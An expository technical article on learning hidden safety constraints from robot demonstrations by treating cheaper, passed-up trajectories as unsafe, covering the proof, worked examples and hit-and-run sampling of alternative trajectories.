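# Inferring what is unsafe from the cheaper alternatives a demonstrator passed up

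## The setting: a known cost and a hidden constraint

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a machine learns a skill by watching someone perform it. Much of the work tries to recover what the demonstrator wants, in the form of a cost function (or its negative, a reward function) that the demonstrated behavior optimizes. Roboticists call this inverse optimal control or inverse reinforcement learning. Constraint learning instead starts with a known cost function and tries to infer what the demonstrator refuses to do while optimizing it.

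Earlier researchers had mostly inferred constraints from a single task. In 2016, Li and Berenson sampled feasible poses around the waypoints of one demonstration and treated areas where they found few as constrained. In 2017, Knepper and colleagues studied how a "surprising" action by one partner in a joint task can lead the other to infer the fact that explains it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, December 2018) posed the problem of learning one constraint that many tasks share, and proposed inferring it from the lower-cost trajectories that a demonstrator passed up.

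### The demonstrator's problem

Suppose a delivery robot is in an apartment whose owner has just varnished part of the living-room floor. The robot's sensors cannot tell wet varnish from dry, and nobody has told it about the varnish. The owner drives the robot by remote control from the door to the window, curving around the varnished patch.

The robot's *state* describes its situation at one moment, such as its position and heading. Its *controls* are the commands to its wheels. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and control; for example, a robot with car-like steering cannot slide sideways. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and controls the robot goes through to carry out a task. A *cost function* assigns each trajectory a number that a good driver keeps low, such as the distance traveled. A *constraint* divides trajectories into permitted and forbidden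 ones, and a forbidden trajectory is unacceptable however low its cost.

In these terms the owner is solving an optimization problem, which Chou and colleagues call the forward problem. Write ξ for a trajectory, xₜ for the state at step t and uₜ for the control at step t. The owner chooses ξ to minimize the cost c(ξ), subject to four conditions:

- xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) at every step, where f is the dynamics (known to the robot)
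- uₜ lies within the control limits at every step (known)
- the trajectory begins at the task's start and ends at its goal (known)
- φ(xₜ, uₜ) lies outside a set A at every step (the robot knows φ but not A)

The set A is the *unsafe set*, here the wet patch. The cost function, the start and the goal may change from task to task, but the unsafe set stays the same, which makes it worth learning. If a robot works out from a trip to the window where the varnish is, it can use that knowledge on a trip to the kitchen.

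The *feature map* φ takes a state and a control and returns the quantities that the constraint is about. The space of those quantities is the *constraint space*. For the varnish, φ discards the heading and keeps the position, so the constraint space is the floor plan. Chou and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot on hilly ground that slips where the slope is too steep. There φ returns the slope at the robot's position, taken from a known elevation map, so the constraint space is a line of slope values, and the unsafe set is every slope of 0.05 or more. After dividing the range from 0 to 0.15 into steps of 0.005, they recovered that limit exactly from one demonstration. A slope limit, unlike a list of forbidden map positions, can also apply on hills where nobody has driven the robot.

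In this formulation, a single bad moment makes the whole trajectory unsafe. The robot violates the constraint if it touches the varnish even once. The method can also handle constraints that depend on several moments together, though most of the theory concerns constraints on single moments.

A demonstration is then a trajectory that satisfies all four conditions and costs at most (1+δ) times the lowest cost those conditions allow, for some suboptimality bound δ. When δ = 0, the demonstrator is optimal.

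### The learner's problem

In the inverse problem, the learner must recover A from one or more demonstrations, possibly of different tasks. It also receives each task's cost function, the dynamics, the control limits, the starts and goals, and the feature map.

That is a lot to know in advance, and the assumption of a known cost most needs justifying. If the robot did not know whether its owner cared about distance, a curved path could mean that the owner was avoiding something or that the owner likes to drive past the bookshelf. Chou and colleagues fix the cost function to remove this ambiguity. Their method infers constraints from a known objective, and they describe it as the complement of inverse optimal control, which finds the objective when the constraints are known.

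The formulation has changed little since the 2018 paper. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe the unsafe region with a function of state and control that must never exceed zero, and they maximize reward where that paper minimizes cost. In their main setting, the learner still knows the reward but no longer knows the dynamics, so it estimates them from the demonstrations.

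### What safe demonstrations leave open

Every demonstration is safe by assumption, so if the owner drives the robot across a stretch of floor, the robot can conclude that this stretch is dry. It can't conclude anything about the rest of the floor from the path alone. The path fits the hypothesis that there is no varnish anywhere, but it also fits the hypothesis that the entire room is wet except for the strip the robot drove along. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the second hypothesis a trivial solution and describes the inference problem as ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well.

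Chou and colleagues measured the gap on a small example, a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe set and four shortest safe paths around it. Each of the 25 squares may be safe or unsafe, so before any demonstration there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. Read only as a record of safe squares, the four demonstrations reduce this to 2⁸ = 256, because no path entered eight of the squares. Once the learner also took into account the shorter paths that the demonstrator had passed up, only 3 candidates were left.

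The learner therefore needs another source of negative information. It could learn by trial, but a robot that tests for wet varnish by driving over it damages the varnish. Methods for cautious exploration reduce such visits without ruling them out. The learner could also study recordings of less careful drivers, but Zhang and colleagues object that these may contain real violations, which can be difficult or unsafe to collect. The remaining option is to use the demonstrator's own competence. The owner wanted a short path and drove a long one, so the shorter paths that were physically possible are candidates for negative examples, and nobody has to drive them. Zhang and colleagues (2026) also rely on the demonstrator's competence, generating better-scoring alternatives inside a learned model of the robot.

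### Constraint or penalty

One could object that this doesn't require a new kind of learning, because inverse reinforcement learning can also explain the owner's detour. It would suppose that each step on the varnish carries an added penalty. If that penalty is high enough, the demonstrated path around the varnish is optimal.

A penalty differs from a hard constraint in that a large enough reward can justify incurring it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, for which avoiding collisions with pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint than a soft penalty on the reward. Liu and colleagues use the term "soft constraint" for an intermediate case, a cap on the expected total of some harm, which allows a bad outcome on some trajectories if it is rare enough. The forward problem above has a hard constraint.

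*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (2019), the longer journal version of Chou, Berenson and Ozay's work, compares the two approaches in two examples. One is a grid world of three rows and eight columns. The goal is in the top row, and the demonstrator starts directly below it in the bottom row. Every square in the middle row is unsafe except the leftmost. The demonstrator walks four squares left, two up and four right, taking ten moves when the direct route would take two. Each move subtracts 1 point, and leaving the grid at the goal earns 12, so the demonstration scores 2.

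The penalty in this example is 3 points at the two ends of the unsafe stretch and rises to 9 points in the square directly under the goal. It fits the demonstration because the best route through any of the seven unsafe squares now scores 1, one point less than the demonstrator's route. But if the robot starts from the bottom right corner, the safe route takes 13 moves and scores −1, while going straight up through the unsafe square at the right-hand end takes 5 moves and scores 4, even after the penalty. An optimal planner therefore takes the unsafe route. Moving the goal also produced an unsafe path. From the same single demonstration, the constraint-learning method established that all seven squares were unsafe, and a planner that treats them as forbidden avoids them from any start and for any goal.

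The other example replaces the grid with a plane containing a square obstacle that extends from −2 to 2 in both directions. In its two demonstrations, the demonstrator minimizes the sum of squared step lengths. Given only that the obstacle was a box, the constraint learner recovered its four sides exactly. For the penalty version, Chou and colleagues supplied the obstacle's location, which is the harder half of the problem, so the learner had to find only a weight λ, the penalty for each time step spent inside. A weight of λ = 0.15 was enough to make both demonstrations optimal, but with other starts and goals the same weight gave paths that cut through the box.

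Neither example proves that penalties must fail. A much larger λ would have fitted the two demonstrations just as well, because neither enters the box and incurs a penalty, and it would also have kept the new paths out. But the learner cannot determine from the demonstrations how large the penalty needs to be. They give only a lower bound, which depends on how long the detour was in the tasks the learner happened to see.

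Liu and colleagues show this dependence with a calculation. Suppose the shortest path earns a reward of 10 and runs through a state s, the second-shortest path earns 9 and avoids s, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1 + η on s, for any small positive η, explains the choice because it reduces the shortest path's value to 9 − η. In a new environment, the second path earns 9 − 2η while the penalized shortest path is still worth 9 − η, so an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest path and enters s. It would still avoid s if it had instead learned "never enter s".

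Penalties are, however, easier to learn. Learning a constraint by reinforcement learning usually requires three nested optimizations, over the constraint, the weight that enforces it, and the agent's behavior. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proved that the weight doesn't need its own optimization when any nonnegative multiple of a candidate constraint function is also a candidate, because the learned function can then absorb the weight. Their simplified method matched or beat earlier constraint learners on a set of simulated control tasks.

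Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed in theory the advantage of learning a correction to the reward. Their bound on the number of samples is larger for constraint learning by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000. But they also showed that a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel out a learned reward correction and make the agent unsafe, while a learned constraint still protects it wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap. This is compatible with the result of Hugessen and colleagues, who mainly wanted to reproduce the expert's behavior, whereas Yue and colleagues asked whether what is learned stays safe in a new environment.

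This kind of reuse has also worked on a robot task. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned from demonstrations to steer around four cups arranged in two irregular shapes. When the experimenters moved the starting points and goals but kept the learned constraint, the robot still avoided the cups.

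## Why a cheaper alternative must be unsafe

The owner drove the robot the long way around to the window, and the robot can plan several shorter routes that it could physically have driven. Each is a *cheaper alternative*, meaning a trajectory that does the demonstrated task, meets every constraint the robot knows about, and has a lower cost than the demonstration. Chou and colleagues build their method on the claim that such a trajectory must break the constraint the robot does not know. The claim follows from a few premises.

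### The premises and the proof

Here ξ is the demonstration, ξ′ is the alternative, and c* is the cost of the cheapest safe trajectory, meaning one that satisfies every constraint on the task, including the hidden one.

1. The demonstration is safe.
2. The demonstration costs at most (1+δ) times c*.
3. The learner computes costs with the demonstrator's true cost function c.
4. The learner knows every constraint except the hidden one.
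5. The alternative satisfies all the known constraints, and its cost c(ξ′) is less than c(ξ)/(1+δ).

Begin with an optimal demonstrator, so that δ = 0. Premise 2 then gives c(ξ) ≤ c*, and premise 5 gives c(ξ′) < c(ξ).

Now suppose that ξ′ never enters the unsafe set. It satisfies all the known constraints, and by premise 4 there are no others left for it to break. So ξ′ is a safe trajectory for the task, and it cannot cost less than the best one: c* ≤ c(ξ′). Putting the three inequalities together gives

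c(ξ′) < c(ξ) ≤ c* ≤ c(ξ′),

which is impossible, because no number is less than itself. The alternative therefore enters the unsafe set at least once. For a larger δ, replace c(ξ) in the chain with c(ξ)/(1+δ), which premise 2 also keeps at or below c*.

The proof assumes that a best safe trajectory exists, but one might not. If the edge of the wet patch were forbidden and every point just outside it were allowed, a driver could always do slightly better by passing closer to the edge. The journal version of Chou and colleagues' work avoids this problem by assuming that the safe set is compact (bounded, and including its own edge).

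Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the result for part of a trajectory. Their learner starts from a state on the demonstration, tries different controls for a few steps and adds up the reward. A short stretch can score well but leave the robot badly placed, for instance facing away from the window. So they add the most reward the robot could still safely collect from where the stretch ends, or minus infinity if no safe continuation exists. If the total is higher than the demonstrator's, the stretch must break the constraint. Otherwise, the stretch and its best safe continuation would form a safe trajectory with more reward than an optimal demonstrator's. The lemma requires the demonstrator to be globally optimal, meaning that no safe trajectory earns more reward. Zhang and colleagues call their assumptions sufficient conditions and do not expect them to hold exactly in practice.

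The same argument applies to problems that don't involve motion. *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2020) studies linear programs (optimization problems with a linear cost and linear constraints) in which the cost is known but some or all of the constraints are not. In one example, a dieter minimizes something known, such as calories, subject to nutritional requirements and private rules about what is palatable. If the dieter's plan is optimal, any plan with fewer calories that meets the nutritional requirements must break a private rule.

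Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh also show that a constraint explaining the observed choice always exists. If the observed plan is x⁰ and the cost of a plan x is c·x, one such constraint is c·x ≥ c·x⁰, which permits the observed plan and forbids exactly the cheaper ones. When the plan is a diet, this constraint explains the person's choice but is a very poor description of their taste in food.

### What each premise contributes

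Premises 2 to 5 each exclude a different reason why a cheaper route might have gone unused and still be dry.

Without premise 2, the owner may have overlooked a dry gap behind the sofa that offers a cheaper, safe route. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) consider demonstrators who are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to their path would lower its cost. Such a demonstrator can pass up a cheaper safe path, for example by going around the longer side of an obstacle. They think it can be unreasonable to ask people for demonstrations that are nearly optimal among all possible paths, because people are not always experts at a task.

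Without premise 3, the owner may have been trying to save battery power while the robot compared routes by length. The short route may then be dry, and the owner may have avoided it only because crossing its thick rug uses more power.

Without premise 4, the robot's model may omit the robot's turning limit. The robot could then plan a sharp corner that nobody could have driven and wrongly infer that the owner avoided it because of varnish. A second hidden rule about floor positions would do less harm. If some floorboards were also loose, the unsafe set would be the wet patch plus the loose boards, and the robot should avoid both.

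Premise 5 requires the alternative to be cheaper than the demonstrated route and to satisfy every known constraint. A straight line through the wall is shorter than any real route, but the owner passed it up because of the wall. A tour of the entire room satisfies every known constraint, but an owner who wanted a short path would have passed it up whether the floor was wet or dry.

The chain of inequalities uses the other premises but not Premise 1. Suppose the owner's demonstration had clipped the varnish, at a cost no higher than that of the best safe route. Any cheaper route would still cost less than the best safe route, so it would also be unsafe. But the robot could no longer work out where. If the cheaper route shared the stretch where the owner clipped the varnish, that stretch might be its only unsafe part, and the robot would learn nothing about the places where the two routes differ.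 Premise 1 lets the robot treat every state on the demonstration as safe, which it needs to do to narrow down the location of the unsafe set.

### A path with one free waypoint

In the smallest example, a robot goes from (0,0) to (2,0) in two steps, and the demonstrator chooses only the waypoint in between. The cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, as in the box example of the previous section. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same cost and notes that similar ones are common in constraint learning as a way to favor short paths.

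Steps may have any length, so the only known constraints are the start and the goal. The hidden constraint applies to the waypoints, not to the lines between them. Chou and colleagues use the same convention in their discrete-time experiments, where a line joining two safe waypoints sometimes crosses the unsafe set.

For a waypoint at (x, y), the cost is

x² + y² + (2 − x)² + y² = 2[(x − 1)² + y²] + 2.

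The expression in square brackets is the squared distance from the waypoint to (1,0), the midpoint of the straight route. The demonstrator chose (1,1), which is at distance 1, so the demonstration costs 4. Another waypoint is cheaper exactly when

(x − 1)² + y² < 1,

that is, when it lies in the open disc of radius 1 around (1,0). "Open" means that the circle itself does not count.

If the demonstrator is optimal, every path through a waypoint in the disc is unsafe. Such a path has only three states, and the demonstration shows that the start and the goal are safe, so the waypoint must be unsafe. This holds for each point in the disc, so one demonstration with one bend proves the whole disc unsafe. The disc would be smaller if δ were above zero.

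| Waypoint | Cost | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | unsafe |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | unsafe |
| (1, 1) | 4 | safe, because the demonstrator used it |
| (1, −1) | 4 | nothing |
| (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | nothing |

If the demonstrator had chosen (1,0) instead, the path would have cost 2, the lowest cost any waypoint can give. There would be no cheaper alternatives, so the robot would learn that (1,0) is safe but couldn't prove that anything is unsafe.

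In general, an optimal demonstrator who picks a waypoint at distance r from (1,0) proves that an open disc of radius r is unsafe, so the robot learns more from a larger detour.

### When the cost is only partly known

The cost function alone determines the shape of that region. If the demonstrator had minimized ordinary path length, the cheaper waypoints would be those whose distances to the start and the goal add up to less than 2√2, or about 2.83. They fill an ellipse that contains the disc and extends beyond it at both ends. The point (2.2, 0) is inside the ellipse, since a path through it has length 2.4, but its squared steps add up to 4.88, so it is outside the disc. A robot that assumed path length when the demonstrator was minimizing squared steps would mark (2.2, 0) as unsafe without grounds.

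When the cost is entirely unknown, a detour is ambiguous. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint can generate the same trajectories. For linear programs, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh note that a candidate set of constraints then only has to make the observed choice optimal for *some* objective, which is a much weaker requirement than making it optimal for a known one.

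Premise 3 is stronger than necessary. The proof uses the cost function only to establish that the alternative is cheaper. The conclusion still follows if the learner has several candidate cost functions, including the true one, and the alternative is cheaper under all of them.

Suppose, for instance, that the robot knows the cost has the form γ₁ times the squared horizontal movement plus γ₂ times the squared vertical movement, added up over the two steps, but does not know the two weights. A waypoint (x, y) is then cheaper than (1,1) when

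γ₁(x − 1)² + γ₂y² < γ₂.

If the robot knows only that both weights are positive, a waypoint with x other than 1 may not be cheaper than the demonstrated one, because γ₁ could be large. The only waypoints that are cheaper under every possible pair of weights are those with x = 1 and y strictly between −1 and 1. The disc shrinks to this line segment, but every point on the segment is still certainly unsafe. If γ₂ could also be negative, the demonstrator might have been trying to move up and down as much as possible, and the robot could not conclude that any waypoint is unsafe.

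Chou, Ozay and Berenson's 2020 paper makes a similar comparison for a learner that relies on local optimality and doesn't sample cheaper paths. The demonstrations went around a box. In one version, the cost function had two unknown weights, each between −5 and 5, and the learner could not establish that any point was safe or unsafe. With negative weights, the demonstrator might have wanted a long path, so the demonstrations were also consistent with a room that had no box. In the other version, there were 20 unknown weights, but all were between 0.001 and 5, so every one penalized movement, and the learner recovered the box exactly. Chou and colleagues observe that the size of the parameter space mattered less than the range of behavior it allowed.

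### What the conclusion leaves open

An *unsafe label* is the conclusion that an alternative enters the unsafe set at least once. It applies to the whole trajectory. If a shorter route to the window crosses four spots where nobody has driven, the label means that at least one of them is wet. That rules out only one of the 16 possible combinations of wet and dry spots, the one in which all four are dry. The robot could infer more about the disc because only one state on each path was in doubt.

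To be labeled unsafe, an alternative must also be strictly cheaper than the demonstration. The waypoint (1, −1) is the mirror image of the demonstrated one and has the same cost. It may be unsafe, or the demonstrator may have picked one of two equally good options. Alternatives that cost more are uninformative too, since an optimal demonstrator would avoid them whether or not they were safe.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats ties differently. It counts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as violating the constraint if it earns the same reward as the expert's policy along a path that does not overlap with the expert's. This does not follow from the five premises. It would need a further assumption, for example that the expert's path is the only optimal one. Under that assumption, (1, −1) and every other undemonstrated point on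 the edge of the disc would be unsafe.

It is also a mistake to skip the cost comparison and treat whatever the demonstrator avoided as suspect, because a path alone gives no information about the floor it misses. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes how a learning algorithm can make this mistake. The paper treats constraint learning as a game in which one player looks for a high-reward policy and the other looks for a constraint that penalizes this policy as much as possible relative to the expert's. Designers often also reward the first player for some randomness, so it visits every reachable state with some probability. The second player then does best by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. This constraint rules out safe states too, and is likely to work badly when the task changes. Kim and colleagues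 therefore use demonstrations of many different tasks, which together visit more of the safe states.

A learner that doesn't know the reward can still use demonstrations to learn what is safe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) considers constraints that cap the expected total of some quantity, and proves that any mixture of safe demonstrated behaviors also satisfies them. The learner can therefore plan within the set of these mixtures with a guarantee of safety. It can't prove that anything outside the set is unsafe, because without a known cost it can't identify a cheaper alternative. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to such mixtures can only replay what it has seen, and may perform very poorly on a new task.

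Premise 2 compares the cost of the demonstration with the cost of the best safe trajectory, so the proof needs no theory of what the demonstrator was thinking. People often put the argument informally as "if that route had been safe, the demonstrator would have taken it", which invites the objection that the owner may never have considered the route. The objection does not affect the proof, because premise 2 can be true of someone who drove by habit or found a good path by luck. It can even be true of a demonstrator that does not think, such as the path-planning program that produced the demonstration on hilly ground from which Chou and colleagues recovered the slope limit. Conversely, if an owner carefully weighed ten routes and still chose one that cost more than premise 2 allows, the robot would have no grounds for calling the other nine unsafe.

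## How cheaper trajectories are found

The proof assumes that a cheaper trajectory is given, but the robot has to find one. On the 5 × 5 grid, Chou and colleagues could list every path shorter than the demonstration. In continuous space there are infinitely many candidates, and almost none of them qualify. The robot's wheels probably can't follow a random curve from the door to the window, and random wheel commands will probably take it somewhere else. Finding a trajectory that the wheels can follow, that reaches the window, and that is cheaper than the demonstration is a planning problem, which Chou and colleagues call the most difficult part of constraint learning.

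A planner can stop once it has one good trajectory, but the learner looks for thousands of different ones, because near-copies of the same route give the same information again. Unlike an ordinary planner, the learner can start from the demonstration, which already obeys the dynamics and reaches the goal, and work from there to other trajectories.

### The set to be sampled

The learner samples from the set of all trajectories ξ′ that meet the known constraints and have a cost below c(ξ), the cost of the demonstration ξ. If the demonstrator may be suboptimal, the threshold is c(ξ)/(1+δ) instead.

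A trajectory with ten positions on a floor plan and nine controls, each given by two numbers, is a list of 38 numbers, or a point in 38-dimensional space. The cheaper alternatives fill a region of that space. If the demonstrator is optimal, the demonstration lies on the region's edge because its cost equals the limit that defines the region.

### Hit-and-run sampling

Hit-and-run sampling is a random walk inside such a region. Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, credit it to Boneh and Golan in 1979 and to Smith in 1984, who proposed it independently. Chou and colleagues start the walk at the demonstration and repeat three steps:

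1. Pick a random direction r.
2. Find the ends of the line through the current point in that direction, meaning the smallest and largest β for which ξ′ + βr stays in the region.
3. Draw β uniformly between those ends, move to ξ′ + βr, and record the new trajectory.

In the long run, the recorded points spread evenly over the region.

The one-waypoint example is small enough to work by hand. Its region is the open disc of radius 1 around (1, 0), and the demonstrator chose the waypoint (1, 1). Let v be the current waypoint minus (1, 0), and let r have length 1. The line leaves the disc where |v + βr|² = 1, which gives

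β² + 2(v·r)β + |v|² − 1 = 0.

At the start, v = (0, 1). Suppose the first direction is (0.6, −0.8). The equation becomes β² − 1.6β = 0, so β can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.6. The lower limit is 0 because the demonstration is on the edge of the disc. If the random draw is 0.5, the walk moves to the waypoint (1.3, 0.6). The table continues from there, with directions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

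| Step | Direction | Range of β | β drawn | New waypoint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 to 1.6 | 0.5 | (1.3, 0.6) | 2.90 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.1 to 0.5 | −0.9 | (0.4, 0.6) | 3.44 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1.4 to 0.2 | −1.1 | (0.4, −0.5) | 3.22 |

The demonstration cost 4, so if the demonstrator is optimal, all three new waypoints are unsafe. This inference holds after only three steps, when the samples are still far from uniform. A walk that spreads slowly may miss parts of the region, so the learner learns less, but this doesn't produce false labels.

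### Linear dynamics and quadratic cost

Realistic trajectories have many free waypoints. The shape of the region determines how hard it is to find the ends of a line through it. Chou and colleagues use three versions of the walk. The simplest applies when the dynamics are linear, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ for known matrices A and B, and the cost is quadratic, c(ξ) = ξᵀVξ, where V is a symmetric matrix of cost weights.

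If we ignore the dynamics for a moment, the region is an ellipsoid, and Chou and colleagues find the ends of a line by solving (ξ′ + βr)ᵀV(ξ′ + βr) = ξᵀVξ. Multiplied out, this is an ordinary quadratic equation in β:

(rᵀVr)β² + 2(rᵀVξ′)β + c(ξ′) − c(ξ) = 0.

Inside the region, the constant term is negative, so one solution is positive and the other negative, and the walk can move either way along the line.

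A random direction changes the states and the controls independently, so the new list of numbers usually describes a motion that the robot's dynamics don't allow. Chou and colleagues repair the list with a matrix D₁, which keeps the first state and all the controls and replaces each later state with Axₜ + Buₜ, where xₜ and uₜ are the list's entries for the previous step.

Take a robot on a line whose control is simply added to its position, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. With three states, the list is (x₁, u₁, x₂, u₂, x₃), and the matrix is

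```
       1  0  0  0  0
       0  1  0  0  0
D₁  =  1  1  0  0  0
       0  0  0  1  0
       0  0  1  1  0
```

Suppose the walk proposes (0, 1, 5, 1, 7), which is impossible because a control of 1 can't take the robot from 0 to 5. Multiplying by D₁ gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 6). The second state is now right, but the third is still wrong because the matrix computed it from the old second state. Multiplying again gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 2), which is consistent, so further multiplications change nothing. In general, a trajectory with T states needs T − 1 multiplications.

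The learner then measures the cost of the repaired trajectory by replacing V in the quadratic equation with (D₁ᵀ⁻¹)′ V D₁ᵀ⁻¹, where the exponent T − 1 is the number of multiplications and the prime denotes the transpose. In effect, the walk chooses the controls, and multiplying by D₁ gives the states they lead to. The cost is still quadratic, so the same formula gives the ends of the line.

Control limits would cut off parts of the ellipsoid, so Chou and colleagues leave them out of its equation and discard any sample that exceeds them. This works if the permitted controls fill some volume. If a control had to equal one exact value, random samples would almost never match it.

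Rejection would fail the same way for the goal, since a random trajectory almost never ends exactly there. Chou and colleagues instead add a penalty to the cost, equal to α times the squared distance between the trajectory's last state and the goal. The demonstration reaches the goal, so its cost, c(ξ), doesn't change. A sampled trajectory must cost less than the demonstration even with the penalty included, so if costs are never negative, it misses the goal by less than √(c(ξ)/α). With a demonstration cost of 4 and α = 10¹⁰, the weight in their simplest experiment, the miss is under 0.00002.

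Strictly speaking, such a trajectory violates premise 5, because stopping short would make it slightly cheaper. At this weight, the possible saving is tiny compared with the experiment's 0.1-wide grid cells.

### Other costs and other dynamics

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is convex but not quadratic, a line still enters the region once and leaves it once. These two points have no general formula, so the learner finds them numerically, by trying values of β until c(ξ′ + βr) is close enough to c(ξ).

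With nonlinear dynamics or a non-convex cost, a line may cross the region in several separate pieces. Chou and colleagues then draw β from a wide range around 0, instead of looking for the ends, and check whether the resulting trajectory belongs to the region. If it doesn't, they cut the range at the failed value, keep the side that contains 0, and draw again. The range therefore shrinks toward β = 0, the current trajectory, which is already in the region. They give up on a direction if the range becomes shorter than a threshold, 10⁻¹⁰ in their experiments.

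For example, suppose the walk in the disc is at (1.3, 0.6) and is about to move horizontally, but the robot knows that a table occupies the strip from x = 0.5 to x = 0.9. The permitted values of β now form two pieces, from −1.1 to −0.8 and from −0.4 to 0.5. The search might go like this:

- It starts with the range −2 to 2 and draws 1.4, which is outside the disc. The range becomes −2 to 1.4.
- It draws −0.6, which is on the table. The range becomes −0.6 to 1.4.
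- It draws 0.2, which is permitted, and the walk moves to (1.5, 0.6).

For this step, the second failure ruled out the piece beyond the table. If the first draw had been −0.9, the walk would have jumped across the table.

Statisticians use a similar search, the "shrinkage" procedure in *Slice Sampling*, to draw from a set whose ends they don't know. *Geodesic Slice Sampler for Multimodal Distributions with Strong Curvature* (2025) describes combining shrinkage with hit-and-run.

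Chou and colleagues state that their version still approaches a uniform distribution, though more slowly than on a convex region. For the speed, they cite *Hit-and-Run for Sampling and Planning in Non-Convex Spaces* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Gabillon and colleagues, 2016), the first analysis of hit-and-run on non-convex sets. It proves that the number of steps needed grows at most with the sixth power of the dimension. The trajectory above has 38 numbers, and 38⁶ is about 3 billion, so the result is useful mainly as proof that the growth isn't exponential.

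The theorem also assumes that the region is connected, that it is a smooth, volume-preserving distortion of a convex set, and that its boundary has no sharp corners. A set of cheaper trajectories may have none of these properties. For instance, the set may be disconnected if a known table separates the routes on its left from those on its right.

### Why the learner samples short segments

Even a large sample may do little to locate the unsafe set, because an unsafe label doesn't identify which of a long trajectory's many states are unsafe.

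On the 5 × 5 grid, which has 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, this ambiguity reduces the number of sets a label can exclude. A label on a path with one uncertain cell excludes every set in which that cell is safe, which is half of them. With three uncertain cells, it excludes only the 2²² sets in which all three are safe, or one eighth of the total. With ten, it excludes one set in 1,024.

Chou and colleagues resample only a short segment of the demonstration and keep the rest fixed. The fixed part is known to be safe, so the unsafe state must lie in the resampled segment. If only one waypoint moves, its new position must be unsafe.

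The learner can vary one segment of a trajectory by running the walk on the full trajectory while holding most waypoints fixed. It then compares total costs, so the conclusion is valid for any cost function. It is faster to cut out the segment, sample replacements with the same end states, and compare their costs with the original's, but this is valid only if a cheaper segment always makes the whole trajectory cheaper.

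Chou and colleagues guarantee this by requiring a *strictly monotone* cost. Let h(c, x, u) be the accumulated cost after the robot reaches state x at cost c and applies control u. The cost is strictly monotone if h(c₁, x, u) < h(c₂, x, u) whenever c₁ < c₂, so a saving made early in the trajectory never disappears later.

When a trajectory's cost is a sum of stage costs, one for each step, replacing a segment with a cheaper one and leaving the other steps unchanged lowers the total by the difference between the two segments. If the old segment cost 5 and the new one costs 4, the whole trajectory becomes cheaper by 1. Distance, travel time and the sum of squared step lengths are all sums of this kind.

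By contrast, suppose the owner wants to keep the steepest slope on the route as gentle as possible. If that slope is outside the segment, replacing the segment with a gentler one doesn't change the total cost, so the new trajectory isn't evidence that anything is unsafe. With some other cost functions, a cheaper segment could even raise the total.

The dynamics also limit how short a segment can be. If the controls accelerate the robot instead of moving it directly, the new segment must match the demonstration's position and velocity at both ends, or the robot couldn't continue along the fixed part. With one free state in the middle, each axis has two accelerations to choose and two conditions to meet, the final position and the final velocity, so only the demonstrator's own controls work. A cheaper alternative therefore needs at least two free states, and its label may not show which of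 two cells is unsafe.

### Sample counts, run times and thin sets

Chou and colleagues ran their experiments in MATLAB on a 2017 laptop. The table gives the sampling effort for the five experiments that used a grid. In the last three, the robot is a *Dubins car*, a standard simplified car that moves at constant speed and steers with a limited turning rate.

| Experiment | System | Trajectories sampled | Sampling time |
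|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped unsafe set | control moves the robot directly | 300,000 | 11.5 minutes |
| Two unsafe regions | control accelerates the robot | 150,000 | 4.5 minutes |
| One unsafe region | Dubins car | 10,000 | 2 hours |
| Human drivers in a simulator | Dubins car | 10,000 | 1 hour |
| Slope limit on hilly ground | Dubins car | 10,000 | 30 minutes |

By these figures, sampling produced about 435 trajectories per second for the simplest system and about 1.4 for the Dubins car in the third row, roughly 300 times fewer. Computing the unsafe set afterward took 2 to 4.5 minutes in every case, so sampling took almost all of the time for the car.

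Chou and colleagues attribute such slowdowns to "thin" sets of cheaper trajectories, which tend to arise when the dynamics are highly constrained. A small early change to the car's steering shifts the rest of its path, so most changes make it miss the goal. In most directions, the walk can therefore take only a tiny step before it leaves the set, and successive samples are nearly identical.

The theory for convex regions shows that thinness can greatly increase the number of steps. If a region in n dimensions contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside a ball of radius R, an older result by Lovász and Vempala bounds the number of steps by a multiple of n²R², apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting point and the desired accuracy. Kook and Vempala point out that this rate is the best possible in terms of n and R, as a long cylinder of radius 1 shows. Making such a cylinder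 ten times longer can therefore require about a hundred times as many steps.

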